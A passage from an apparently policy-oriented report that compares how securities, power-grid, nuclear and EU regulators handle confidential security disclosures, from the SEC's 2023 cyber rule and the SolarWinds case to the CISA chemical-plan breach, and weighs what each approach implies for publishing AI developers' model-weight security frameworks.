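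There were also few disclosures to study at first. Of the 71,505 Form 8-Ks that companies filed in 2022, only 35 reported material cybersecurity incidents. In discussing the rule's costs, the SEC mentions no attack traced to a filing. This is weak evidence that filings are safe, because a thief would have no reason to admit using one, and an investigator would find it hard to prove which public documents the thief had read.

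One of the first large reports under the new rule shows that attackers may learn far more from what they steal than from a public filing. In January 2024 Microsoft reported that hackers linked to a foreign state had taken emails from some of its staff, including senior leaders. After shutting them out of the email accounts, it explained in a blog post that they had got in by guessing the password of an old test account. In March it reported in an amended filing that the hackers were using information from the stolen emails to try to reach other systems, including source code repositories.

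People more often complain that such filings contain too little. One lawyers' group warned during the consultation that the proposed list of questions would produce boilerplate, standard text that fits any company. The SEC thought that requiring enough detail to inform a reasonable investor would help prevent this. But narrowing the rule also made boilerplate easier to write, because it removed the questions whose answers would differ most between companies.

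### Criminals who report their victims

In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, claimed to have stolen data from MeridianLink, which makes software for banks and other lenders. The gang then complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had failed to report the attack within four business days, and posted evidence of the complaint online to pressure the company.

The gang had misread the rule. Companies did not have to comply with the incident requirement until December 2023, and the four days start when a company decides that an incident is material. Even so, the tactic was new, and other gangs could use it correctly.

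The gang used the company's duty to report as a threat. It didn't learn anything from a filing, so this is different from the problem raised in the roadmap objection, and removing technical details from reports does nothing to stop it. The threat works only against a company that has not reported on time, because once a company has filed, the criminal has nothing left to reveal to the regulator. The stolen data may still be useful for blackmail.

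A thief could try the same with model weights, by threatening to tell the AI Office about a theft that a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice was hiding. The threat would be unpleasant for the company, though the regulator would benefit from learning about the theft. A state intelligence service would have little interest in making such a threat.

### SEC v. SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes software that other organisations use to manage their networks. In an attack that became public in December 2020, hackers linked to Russia hid malicious code in the company's software updates, which customers including US government departments then installed. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the state of the company's security. The events came before the 2023 rule, so the case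 rested on older fraud laws and disclosure duties.

The SEC objected to the warning about cybersecurity risks in the company's official filings, which it thought too general for a company that knew of serious problems. It also objected to a "Security Statement" on the company's website, written mainly for customers, which described the company's practices in areas such as passwords and access to systems. According to the SEC's complaint, people inside the company knew that its actual practices were much worse. An engineer had warned in 2018 that the set-up for remote access was not very secure.

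In July 2024 the judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the case. He found that the company had warned investors adequately about the risk in its filings, and that the law did not require more detail. He added that very specific warnings may give attackers information to exploit, and may mislead investors about the risks that a company describes less precisely. He also dismissed claims over press releases and blog posts in which the company praised its security in general terms, because a reasonable investor would not rely on such praise.

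The judge let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed. If the SEC's allegations were true, the company had told the public it had access controls and a password policy but did not really apply them. The claim could rest on a statement posted on the company's website instead of filed with the SEC, because investors could read it there too.

The two rulings are consistent. The roadmap argument can justify saying nothing about a weakness or describing it only in general terms, but not denying that it exists. SB 53 sets much the same limit for the invented company, which may redact its override but not deny it.

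The ruling does not encourage companies to be specific, however. SolarWinds faced possible liability for concrete statements that investigators could compare with internal documents, but not for vague ones. A lawyer reading the opinion would probably advise clients to publish fewer concrete statements about their controls. Brown was also a defendant, and a security chief who may be held personally liable for a statement has a reason to delete it. The best remedy is to require a minimum of concrete statements, so that companies can't avoid liability by being vague. The 2023 rule does this only weakly, because a company can comply by describing its committees.

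No court decided whether SolarWinds had lied, and the company denied the allegations throughout. The SEC dropped its remaining claim in November 2025 and cannot sue again over the same matter. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases. The July 2024 ruling therefore shows what a regulator may argue but leaves open how hard it is to prove. The dismissal also shows that a duty to be truthful depends on whether the agency in charge still wants to enforce it. Shareholders had already sued, and the company settled for $26 million, but they could sue only because they owned shares. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers private developers, though only California's Attorney General can enforce it.

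### The rule in 2026

The rule has had opponents since the day the SEC adopted it. According to National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Sheriffs Continue to Multiply and Crack Down*, the US Chamber of Commerce argued that Congress had already chosen confidential reporting when it passed a 2022 law. Under that law, companies in critical industries will have to report serious attacks to the government's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours. The government may share those reports among its agencies but may publish them only in anonymous form.

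The SEC had answered this in its final rule. It saw no conflict, because the confidential reports help the government prepare for and respond to attacks, whereas its own rule informs investors. That answer is right, but it doesn't address the Chamber's other complaint, that a victim has to announce an attack before it can finish the repairs.

In 2025 several banking associations petitioned the SEC to abolish Item 1.05, the incident reporting requirement, and the matching requirement for foreign companies. The petition would not change the annual description required under Item 106. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists letters from International Bancshares, a banking company; the National Association of Manufacturers; and a group that includes Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America.

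Item 106 is under separate review as part of Regulation S-K. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, announced a review of the whole regulation and invited suggestions until 13 April, according to Jones Day's *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul* (2026). Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists the idea of simplifying the cybersecurity descriptions to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices".

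The roadmap objection, which companies raised in 2022, was that attackers would read the descriptions. The newer complaint is that the intended readers will ask for improvements after reading them. The SEC is partly sympathetic to this complaint, since it said in 2023 that it meant to inform investors, not to influence how companies manage their security. Legislators who make AI developers publish their frameworks can't easily accept the same argument, because one reason for requiring publication is to press developers to protect their weights better.

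The SEC has taken up other subjects first. National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* predicted that the next proposals would cover matters such as executive pay and shareholder votes. On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed shortening the disclosures on pay, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) reports. Both cybersecurity items appear to remain in force as adopted. If the SEC granted the banks' petition, listed developers would still have to describe their security arrangements once a year, but this rule would no longer require them to announce a theft.

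## The electric grid and nuclear plants: keeping security violations from the public

The SEC makes listed companies describe their cybersecurity but sets no minimum standard for it. US power companies must meet detailed security standards and pay penalties when they break them, but since September 2020 the public has not been able to see who paid, how much or why. Nuclear plants also have binding standards, along with inspectors and mock attacks, and their regulator tells the public slightly more. The grid and nuclear regulators both accepted the argument that detailed findings would guide attackers, but they already had ways to check a company's defences without the public's help.

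### Penalties without names

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body funded by the industry, writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, approves the standards, they bind the companies that own or run the grid. NERC's public register listed 1,744 of these companies in December 2024, according to the *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025), a court filing by a campaigner for grid security. One group of standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection, covers security, including background checks, staff training and access to important computers. FERC approved a new version of the group's physical security standard in September 2026, according to its *Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026).

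When NERC penalises a company, it sends FERC a notice of penalty with the record of the case. The company then has 30 days to ask for a review, and FERC can also start one itself. If neither happens, the penalty takes effect on the 31st day. According to a footnote to Commissioner Richard Glick's concurring statement in FERC (2019), the agency's rules provide for outsiders to intervene only if the penalised company itself has asked for a review.

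FERC's rules normally make a violation public once NERC files the notice, which must name the company. But a case stays confidential if it relates to a cyberattack or if publishing it would endanger the grid, unless FERC decides otherwise. According to FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019), the agency justified this exception in 2006 by arguing that merely naming a company with a vulnerable system could let attackers "focus on a particular entity". FERC also said that the exception was for limited situations.

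In practice, the exception covered almost every security violation. NERC filed its first notices of these violations on 6 July 2010 and asked FERC to keep the violators' names confidential. By August 2019 it had made the same request in every security case but one. That case concerned the Southwestern Power Administration, a federal body that argued that FERC could not fine it, so the notice would have made no sense without the name. FERC's staff keep material confidential when a company or NERC labels it as sensitive, and they decide whether the label is justified only when someone challenges it. Nobody asked for a name until 2018, so for eight years the names stayed secret at NERC's request without FERC assessing whether they should.

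The public versions of the notices still described what had gone wrong and how the "unidentified registered entity" had fixed it, so readers could see details that would interest an attacker but couldn't tell which company they applied to.

### The white paper and the reversal

In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations. The notice did not name the company, but The Wall Street Journal soon reported that it was Duke Energy. Readers could then connect the published details to the company.

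The same month, Michael Mabee, a retired soldier who had spent two decades handling records requests for the federal government, asked FERC for the names of 1,384 violators in 190 cases. FERC's staff decided each request based on whether the name, combined with the published details, would help someone plan an attack. They would release a name if, for example, the company had broken an obsolete rule about how detailed its logs should be.

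In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed reversing the arrangement. A public cover letter would name the violator, the standard it had violated and the penalty amount. A confidential attachment would hold everything else, including the specific requirement violated. The staffs reasoned that the old format was risky because a name might come out through a leak or through "seemingly insignificant details" in the notice. The name would be much less useful to an attacker if the details were never public.

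The table shows how each format would treat the invented company with the two-person rule if it ran part of the grid. The penalty is also invented.

| Format | What the public would read |
|---|---|
| Used from 2010 | An unidentified company's engineer on call could open a protected system alone. The company has removed the override and will pay $50,000. |
| Proposed in August 2019 | The company's name, the standard on access to systems, and $50,000 |
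| Since September 2020 | Nothing |

The staffs conceded that naming violators might attract more hackers, who would scan the companies' systems and send their employees phishing emails. They thought this acceptable because the cover letter would not show where the systems were vulnerable. They also proposed that NERC file notices only after the company had fixed the fault, and that NERC could still ask to keep a name secret in exceptional cases.

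Glick welcomed the proposal because he worried that naming a violator under the existing format might reveal weaknesses in its security. In *Statement of Commissioner LaFleur* (LaFleur, 2019), his colleague Cheryl LaFleur recalled that she had already described the secrecy of the notices as increasingly controversial. The Department of Energy (2019) also generally supported the new format, though it called protecting the grid while reporting violations openly "worthy but challenging".

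The power industry was less enthusiastic. The Joint Trade Associations (2019) acknowledged that the aim was greater transparency, but Utility Dive quotes several of these groups warning that it "can benefit malicious actors". The ISO-RTO Council (2019), which represents regional grid operators, repeated the staffs' point that naming companies could increase hacking. On the other side, the Foundation for Resilient Societies, in its *Comments submitted to FERC* (2019), accused the agency of weak enforcement and predicted catastrophic blackouts. Consumer advocates, state representatives and members of the public also asked for more openness, according to S&P Global (2020).

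On 23 September 2020 the staffs abandoned the proposal and chose a policy more restrictive than the old practice. NERC would ask FERC to treat each notice as entirely confidential, and would stop posting even redacted versions. The staffs concluded from the comments that publishing information about security violations puts the grid at risk.

Companies' comments can show what they fear, but they are weak evidence of what attackers do. The companies also had another reason to object, since they would not want to be publicly named as offenders. One critic replied that adversaries already knew the grid's weaknesses, S&P Global reported. That is probably true of the state intelligence services that have studied the grid for years, but less true of a criminal group choosing its next target.

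The public can still read the standards, the register of companies, and general findings. In October 2025, FERC's staff published a report on the risks they had seen in that year's confidential security audits, according to Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's blog. Such reports are useful to other power companies, but customers can't learn from them whether their local company has broken the rules.

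Secrecy has also covered violations of no interest to hackers. Mabee lists four cases in which NERC combined security violations with failures to keep trees away from power lines, and FERC withheld the violators' names for both kinds of violation. He also says that in several cases power companies asked to recover penalties from their customers, who did not know they might be paying them.

### The lawsuit over the names

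Mabee sued FERC on 18 November 2019. In *Complaint*, Mabee (2019) counted 253 cases since 2010 in which NERC and FERC had hidden the names of the companies involved, nearly 1,500 in all. FERC has since given him 141 names and refused to release 1,349.

FERC (2020) relied on two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. One covers material that another law forbids an agency to release, and here that law was a 2015 act protecting information about critical electric infrastructure. The other covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or safety. In court, FERC (2022) argued that attackers could combine the names with other public information to plan an attack.

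Mabee replied that a terrorist would learn more from NERC's own register, which lists every company and what it does. That is a good answer to the claim that names alone are dangerous, but the register doesn't show which companies have had trouble with their defences. His stronger point was that the companies had repaired all the violations at issue more than five years earlier, and most of them more than ten years earlier. Knowing about a gap that a company closed in 2012 is little help to an attacker, unless the company is still careless in the same way.

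He also argued that FERC's own rules don't treat the name of a facility as sensitive. FERC could answer that it is protecting the link between a name and a weakness. He quoted the rule that makes violations public when NERC files a notice, but he left out the exception for cases where disclosure would endanger the grid.

Mabee's best evidence is two notices that NERC filed on the same day in July 2010, both about the standard on staff training, background checks and access. One company had begun to require signed confirmation of background checks. The other had started checking its staff badges against its personnel records twice a day instead of once, which suggests that a dismissed employee's badge might still work for up to 12 hours. FERC released the second company's name in September 2019 but refused to release the first company's name in January 2021, although the second notice, as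 Mabee quotes it, seems more useful to an intruder. FERC may have had another reason to protect the first company, or its staff may have become more cautious after the reversal four months earlier. Either way, it is hard for outsiders to predict how FERC will apply the test.

In March 2024 FERC asked the court to decide the case without a trial (*Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2024), and Mabee asked for the same. The judge had ruled on neither motion by January 2025, more than five years after the suit began, and does not appear to have ruled since. No court has therefore endorsed or rejected FERC's claim that naming these violators would help attackers.

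A ruling might not settle that question either, because Mabee also argues that FERC never formally designated the names as protected, and the judge could decide the case on that point alone. FERC's argument that disclosure is dangerous has some precedent. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington let the government withhold maps of the areas that would flood if certain dams on the Mexican border failed, because attackers could use the maps to choose a target. But attackers can use a flood map for as long as the dam stands, and they can't use a security fault once it has been repaired.

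FERC can designate material as sensitive for up to five years and can renew the designation. Even after a designation lapses, FERC keeps the material confidential until an official decides to release it. A possible compromise would be to release the companies' names automatically when a designation expires, which would cause the companies some embarrassment but give attackers outdated information.

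### What the public learns about a nuclear plant

Mabee told the court that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) releases the names and locations of plants that break its rules. The NRC does this for security violations too, but it releases very little else about them.

The NRC rates inspection findings by colour. Green means very low significance, and white, yellow and red are progressively worse. The agency publishes findings on matters such as cooling systems in full. In August 2004 it announced that it would stop publishing certain security information, to avoid helping potential attackers. It later began releasing the cover letters of security inspection reports, but not the reports themselves.

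After a security inspection, a member of the public can now learn:

- which plant the inspectors visited, and when;
- whether they found a violation or other shortcoming;
- whether a finding was green or "greater than green", but not whether it was white, yellow or red.

The letter often adds that the plant corrected the problem, or compensated for it, before the inspectors left. It does not explain what the problem was, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, a guard was asleep or an alarm was broken.

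The NRC's practice is close to what the FERC and NERC staffs proposed in 2019 and then abandoned, which was to publish the company's name and a rough indication of what was wrong after the repair. An attack on a reactor could do at least as much harm as an attack on most power companies, so it is odd that the NRC can publish this much and FERC can't. The difference might be justified because a burglar has to travel to a nuclear plant and get past armed guards, while a hacker can try a named power company from another continent at almost no cost. But hackers already scan power companies constantly, and the staffs considered this problem in their 2019 paper and thought it manageable.

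Since 2005 federal law has required the NRC to test each plant at least once every three years with a mock attack, in which a trained team tries to reach and sabotage vital equipment. The NRC reports the results to Congress every year in a classified and an unclassified version, so the public can find out how many mock attacks succeeded across the country, but not at which plants. NRC rules also set a standard for the test by describing the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, but they keep the attackers' exact numbers and weapons secret.

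In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise both its oversight process and its security rules, so these arrangements may change.

### What inspection can replace

When security violations are kept secret, outsiders can't press a company to repair a fault, customers can't avoid a careless company, and researchers can't see whether security is improving. A regulator with binding standards and its own inspectors can still press for repairs, and probably does it better than the public could, because an inspector can open a cabinet or test a door.

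That substitution depends on the inspectors, whom the public can't easily judge either. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty. The NRC had received a complaint about sleeping guards that March and passed it to the plant's owner, Exelon, which found nothing wrong. The agency sent a special inspection team only in September, after a New York television station had obtained the video. The NRC had inspectors based at the plant throughout. Publicity got the problem addressed after inspection had failed to, and it revealed nothing a thief could use once the guards stopped sleeping on duty.

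Hiding a penalty also weakens it. A $10 million fine is small for a company as large as Duke Energy, and damage to its reputation could matter more. Under the current rules, a power company that broke 127 security standards would pay the fine but might keep its reputation. FERC and NERC can still order it to repair its defences, so their system can work without publicity. A regulator that relied on fines alone would lose much of its influence if it kept them secret.

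AI regulators have much less to put in the public's place.

| | Binding minimum standard for security | Who examines the defences | What the public learns about a failure at a named company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric grid | Yes | NERC's regional bodies and FERC's auditors | Nothing |
| Nuclear plants | Yes | NRC inspectors, with mock attacks | The plant, the date, and whether it was "greater than green" |
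| California and New York | No, only the developer's own framework | Nobody routinely | Whatever the company or an investigation reveals |
| Illinois, from 2028 | No, only the developer's own framework | An auditor the developer chooses | A redacted audit report |
| EU Code signatories | A minimum aim, and listed controls that developers can replace with equivalents | AI Office staff, mainly by reading reports | A summary at most |

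If California adopted FERC's policy and let developers keep their security descriptions confidential, it would remove the main check on weight security without a replacement. The EU comes closest to having a substitute, since it can demand information and fine a company that misleads it, but reading a report can miss flaws that testing would find. For example, an inspector who tried the override tool could discover in a few minutes that it doesn't check whether there is an outage.

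The experts Governor Newsom consulted in 2026 proposed a system closer to the nuclear one, in which the state would set baseline standards. His executive order had asked about placing an outside verifier inside each frontier developer, much like the NRC's resident inspectors. If California did both, it could reasonably let developers publish less about how their controls work, but it would also have to protect the verifiers' files.

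Setting up a similar system for AI developers would take years. Congress gave FERC power over grid standards in 2005, the agency approved the first security standards in January 2008, and NERC filed the first penalties for breaking them in July 2010. If a state passed such a law for AI developers in 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would penalise its first company in 2032. Until then, oversight would have to rely heavily on published frameworks, with all their weaknesses.

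AI regulators also can't copy the format NERC used until 2020, in which it described faults publicly without naming the companies. NERC had 1,744 companies on its register, so a description of a fault with staff badges could fit hundreds of them, but journalists still identified Duke Energy. Only about a dozen companies publish frontier AI frameworks, so a description of a theft from an unnamed developer with a data centre in a particular state might fit only one or two. California will face this problem from January 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services has to publish anonymised summaries of safety incidents.

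A notice like the NRC's cover letter would suit a small industry better, because it doesn't depend on hiding the company's name. For the invented company, it might read: "We inspected the controls on access to model weights in March. We found one fault of more than minor significance, which the company corrected before we left." A thief would learn that the company had a fault and corrected it. Employees who knew the override tool still worked would learn that the company had misled the inspectors, and could report it.

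## Breaches of confidential security files held by governments

A law that gives officials information withheld from the public relies on them to keep it secret. Intruders have got into at least two US government systems that held confidential filings. One held chemical plants' security plans and belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the rest of the government on computer security. The other was the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) filing system.

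### The chemical plants' security plans

High-risk chemical plants sent their plans to CISA through a website called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT). CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists what the files could contain. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for an AI developer.

| File | What it could contain | Equivalent for model weights |
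|---|---|---|
| Survey of chemicals | The plant's address, which dangerous chemicals it had, how much, and in what containers | Which models are most capable, and where their weights are |
| Vulnerability assessment | Where the security features were, and gaps such as untrained staff | Implementation and weaknesses |
| Site security plan | Types of fence, lock, alarm and computer security, and how the plant had dealt with its gaps | Controls and some implementation |
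| Vetting records | Names and birth dates of people who sought access to restricted areas | The engineers who can open the weights |

The intruder came in through Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that lets staff log in to an organisation's network from outside. On 10 January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two flaws in it. One let an attacker skip the login and the other let an administrator run any command, so an attacker who used both could take over the device. Ivanti had only a temporary fix. CISA applied it the next day and then ran Ivanti's checking tool daily, according to its executive director, Brandon Wales, in CyberScoop's *Ivanti-linked breach of CISA potentially affected more than 100,000 individuals*. CISA's *ED 24-01*, issued on 19 January, required the rest of the civilian government to apply the same fix by the end of 22 January. The intrusion into CISA's own system began on 23 January.

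The intruder bypassed both the fix and the checking tool and installed a web shell, a small program for sending commands to a machine over the web. The intruder used it several times over two days. CISA took CSAT offline on 26 January, after a security researcher and one of its suppliers warned the agency.

In a letter to the companies, CISA (2024) reported no evidence that the intruder had copied any files or got beyond the Ivanti device. CISA had encrypted the files and described the keys as "hidden from the type of access the threat actor had". Its parent department had been less reassuring two months earlier, in a notice to Congress later published by Grassley (2025), a senator who was investigating the breach. The department said that copies of the keys were stored inside CSAT, though it thought the intruder couldn't have seen them. It also said that CISA had so little visibility into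 the "antiquated" system that it could not rule out theft with a high degree of confidence.

The companies therefore received the more reassuring account, although they had to decide whether to move a camera or change a patrol. Journalists reported the intrusion in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*, and CISA notified Congress on 29 March, but it did not write to the companies until 20 June, 146 days after it had found the intruder. Wales said the agency had waited to notify Congress partly because it was looking for evidence of theft.

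CISA could not write to the 506,191 people in the vetting records because it had no authority to collect their addresses, so it had to ask the companies to pass on the warning voluntarily. Holding less data usually limits the damage from a breach, but here it also made the victims harder to warn.

The department rated the risk to these people as moderate, and CISA offered them 18 months of identity protection. It does not seem to have published a similar assessment of the risk to the plants. It encouraged them to maintain their security and deal with weaknesses in the normal way, and advice quoted by The Washington Times (2024) left each company to judge its own risk. If the intruder did read the plans, this advice was inadequate, because a plant cannot change its fences as quickly as its passwords.

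CISA's experience is discouraging for other regulators, because it was breached even though it knew about the flaws, had applied the recommended fix and was telling other organisations how to respond. California's disaster agency and New York's financial regulator, which receive AI developers' confidential reports, are less specialised in cybersecurity. However, the breached system, CSAT, was old, and its encryption may well have worked.

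CISA also still had files dating back to 2007, although the law behind the programme had lapsed six months before the intrusion. The longer a regulator keeps a file, the greater the chance that an attacker will steal and use it. For the hypothetical developer with a weak server-room wall, telling the regulator about the wall was worthwhile only if that chance stayed below 15 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent for each year that the regulator keeps the file, it reaches 18.5 per cent after four years. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act sensibly requires authorities to delete information they no longer need, but this reduces the risk only if they comply.

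### Unpublished results at the SEC

The SEC's filing system, EDGAR, publishes what companies send it. Companies could also submit test files to check that EDGAR would accept the real ones, and some put their actual unpublished results in the tests. The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got past EDGAR's login controls in 2016 and copied these files. Traders allegedly used them to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October, and made at least $4.1 million.

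The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* describes a theft in May 2016. A company uploaded a test file at 3:32 p.m., and six minutes later the hackers had copied it to a server in Lithuania. Between 3:42 and 3:59, an accomplice bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. At 4:02 the company announced that it expected record earnings, and the accomplice made more than $270,000 by selling the shares over the next day. These are allegations, though two of the traders settled with the SEC in 2020.

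Clayton (2017), in *Testimony on "Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission"*, told senators that the hackers had probably exploited a defect in custom software. The SEC's technical staff had found the intrusion in 2016, repaired the software and reported the incident to another agency. Clayton, who became chairman in May 2017, learned of the intrusion only that August, in connection with an investigation by the enforcement division. He told the public in September.

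The thieves had to trade within minutes, and trading leaves records that investigators can examine. A description of how a developer protects its weights stays useful until the defences change. A state intelligence service could read it without doing anything visible afterwards, so the regulator might never find out that the file had been stolen.

The SEC had not asked for real figures in the test files, so companies could have sent invented ones. After the breach, the SEC began reviewing what kinds of data it collected through EDGAR and whether EDGAR was the right way to collect them. AI developers could also send more confidential information than required by attaching a complete security report when a regulator has asked for a summary, so it helps if the regulator checks for this and sends back what it doesn't need.

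These two cases can't show how often regulators lose confidential files, because unnoticed intrusions can't be counted. They also don't show that publication would have been safer, since it would have given the files to every attacker instead of one group. Publication does have a small advantage over a breach, because the company knows what attackers have been able to read. But regulators receive details that no developer would publish, so the useful comparison is between giving the regulator those details and leaving them with the developer alone.

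### The EU's store of unrepaired flaws

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU to tell the authorities about any flaw in their products that attackers are already exploiting. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily before then. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using the flaw and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a repair or workaround becomes available.

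These reports will describe flaws like those in Ivanti's products, which attackers were using before there was a permanent fix. Anyone who stole such reports could attack every customer of the affected product.

In October 2023, more than 50 security specialists objected to the EU's draft of the law in an open letter. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a constantly updated database of unfixed flaws, which would be a tempting target. They also feared that governments might use the flaws for surveillance, and that researchers would become less willing to report flaws to manufacturers. They asked for a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attack, and for a 72-hour reporting deadline that would start only when a fix was available.

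Because the duty covers only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, a leak would give that attacker no new information but would reveal the flaw to others. Arora and colleagues found that attacks on a software flaw jump after it becomes public, and a stolen report could cause a smaller increase.

The final law keeps the 24-hour deadline but requires less information at that stage. The first warning must identify little more than the exploited flaw and the countries where the product is sold. In the 72-hour notification, the manufacturer describes the general nature of the flaw and indicates how sensitive the information is. The fuller description can wait for the final report, by which time customers can protect themselves.

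Manufacturers file through a single platform, which passes the report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but it can delay this on security grounds. In rare cases, ENISA at first receives only a general description. The Commission set the conditions for delay in December 2025, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Legislators also exempted flaws that only well-meaning researchers have exploited from mandatory reporting, but they did not adopt the ban on intelligence use that the letter requested.

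NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that reporting began on schedule, but the platform opened only on the day the duty began. SIQ's *Reminder* (2026) noted on 19 August that ENISA had not yet published the address for submitting reports. The authorities do not appear to have released figures on the reports received, so it's too early to know whether manufacturers are complying or how often national teams hold reports back.

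The Act covers flaws in products, so an AI developer doesn't have to report a gap in its own access rules, but the supplier of its login service would have to report a flaw that attackers were using. For a few days before the developer heard of the flaw, the platform could therefore contain information on how to get into the developer's systems.

### Lawful ways out

Confidential files can also become public without a break-in. An exemption from public-records law lets an agency refuse requests from journalists and citizens, but people can challenge how the agency applies it. In response to one request, the power regulator FERC withheld the names of most companies that had broken security rules but released 141.

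Lawsuits are harder to keep confidential. The SEC's complaint against the software company SolarWinds made public an engineer's internal warning about remote access. If California sued the invented developer for breaking its two-person rule, the state would have to prove that an engineer had opened the weights alone, and the evidence would reveal how the override worked. A judge can seal documents or limit who reads them, but one side usually has to ask, and courts generally prefer open proceedings. An Attorney General might therefore hesitate to sue over the most sensitive failures, or settle early to keep the details out of court.

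Agencies also pass documents to each other and to legislators. The department sent its notice about CSAT, marked "For Official Use Only", to 14 members of Congress. Grassley was not one of them, but CISA sent him a copy when he asked about the breach, and he published it online. A rule like SB 53's, which limits some filings to staff with a specific need to know, would probably not have stopped him. Publication helped the public by showing that CISA was less sure than it had told the companies. The notice was of little use to attackers because CISA had shut the system down more than a year earlier.

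Staff and contractors can also leak secrets by accident. In May 2026 journalists reported that a contractor's employee had kept passwords and cloud keys for CISA's systems in a public online folder called "Private-CISA". Some of the keys reportedly still worked 48 hours after researchers warned the agency. Grassley (2026) asked CISA to confirm the reports, and the agency said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

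### Checking without a full copy

A regulator can't lose a document it doesn't have. The table shows what four alternatives to giving it a full copy would mean for the invented company, whose on-call engineer can skip the second approval even when there is no outage.

| Method | What officials could learn about the override | What a thief could find at the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | The rule, the exception and any fault the company wrote down | The same |
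| Inspection on site | Whether the override works when there is no outage | The inspectors' notes |
| Viewing without copying | Everything in the document, while they have access | Their notes, and perhaps a list of what they read |
| Filing only the aim and the control | That two people approve access | The same sentence |
| An auditor's signed conclusion | Whether the auditor thinks the control works | The conclusion |

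Britain has tried a form of on-site inspection. From 2010 Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, paid for a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearance examined the software in its products. A board led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published its conclusions each year without detailing the flaws. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in how Huawei developed software and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. The centre also had difficulty confirming that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks. The public learned about the defects without thieves learning much, but the centre was expensive, and inspectors relied on what the company supplied. An AI developer could similarly tidy up its access controls before a visit, so some inspections should be unannounced.

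Auditors for NERC, the power grid's standards body, read companies' evidence in an encrypted "evidence locker" from which they can't extract files, and NERC destroys the evidence afterwards. Companies can also build their own lockers and give the auditors access. The Illinois law on AI audits allows a developer to impose similar limits on its auditor.

If officials read a developer's security plan without keeping a copy, and thieves copied the developer's weights two years later, the regulator could not check what the plan had contained, and the developer might have changed it. The regulator could largely solve this by keeping a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string of characters that a program computes from the text. The hash reveals practically nothing about a long document, but changing a single word produces a different hash. After a theft, the developer would have to produce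 a text that matched the hash. This works only if the developer is required to keep the original.

The early stages of reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act are the closest real example of filing less detail, since authorities first receive only a general account of a flaw. That account is enough for a warning but a poor basis for judging a company's defences, so officials would have to combine such a filing with visits.

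The SEC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2024 Independent Evaluation SEC Implementation of the FISMA of 2014* (2024) presents the findings of Sikich, an accounting firm hired by the inspector general. They include that the SEC needed to improve how it reviewed and approved special access to removable storage devices such as USB sticks. The report identifies the control that needs work without revealing whose devices a thief should target. The inspector general had also used two levels of detail for the EDGAR breach, giving the commissioners non-public results in July 2018 and publishing a separate report with 14 recommendations.

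The inspector general chose Sikich and monitored its work, which avoids the weakness of the Illinois law, where the developer picks its own auditor. But officials who receive only a conclusion can't tell a careful audit from a lax one, and a thief may target the accounting firm instead.

In the invented example of the weak wall, filing a full copy of the plan lowered the yearly risk of theft by 0.20 points on balance, given a 30 per cent chance of a repair and a 5 per cent chance of a leak. If officials instead read the plan in a reading room on the company's premises, and this cuts the chance of a leak to 1 per cent, the reading room is better if they still force a repair more than 22 per cent of the time. If the regulator would otherwise keep the full copy for four years, with the chance of a leak rising to 18.5 per cent, the copy does more harm than good. The reading room is then worthwhile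 even if it leads to a repair only 3 per cent of the time.
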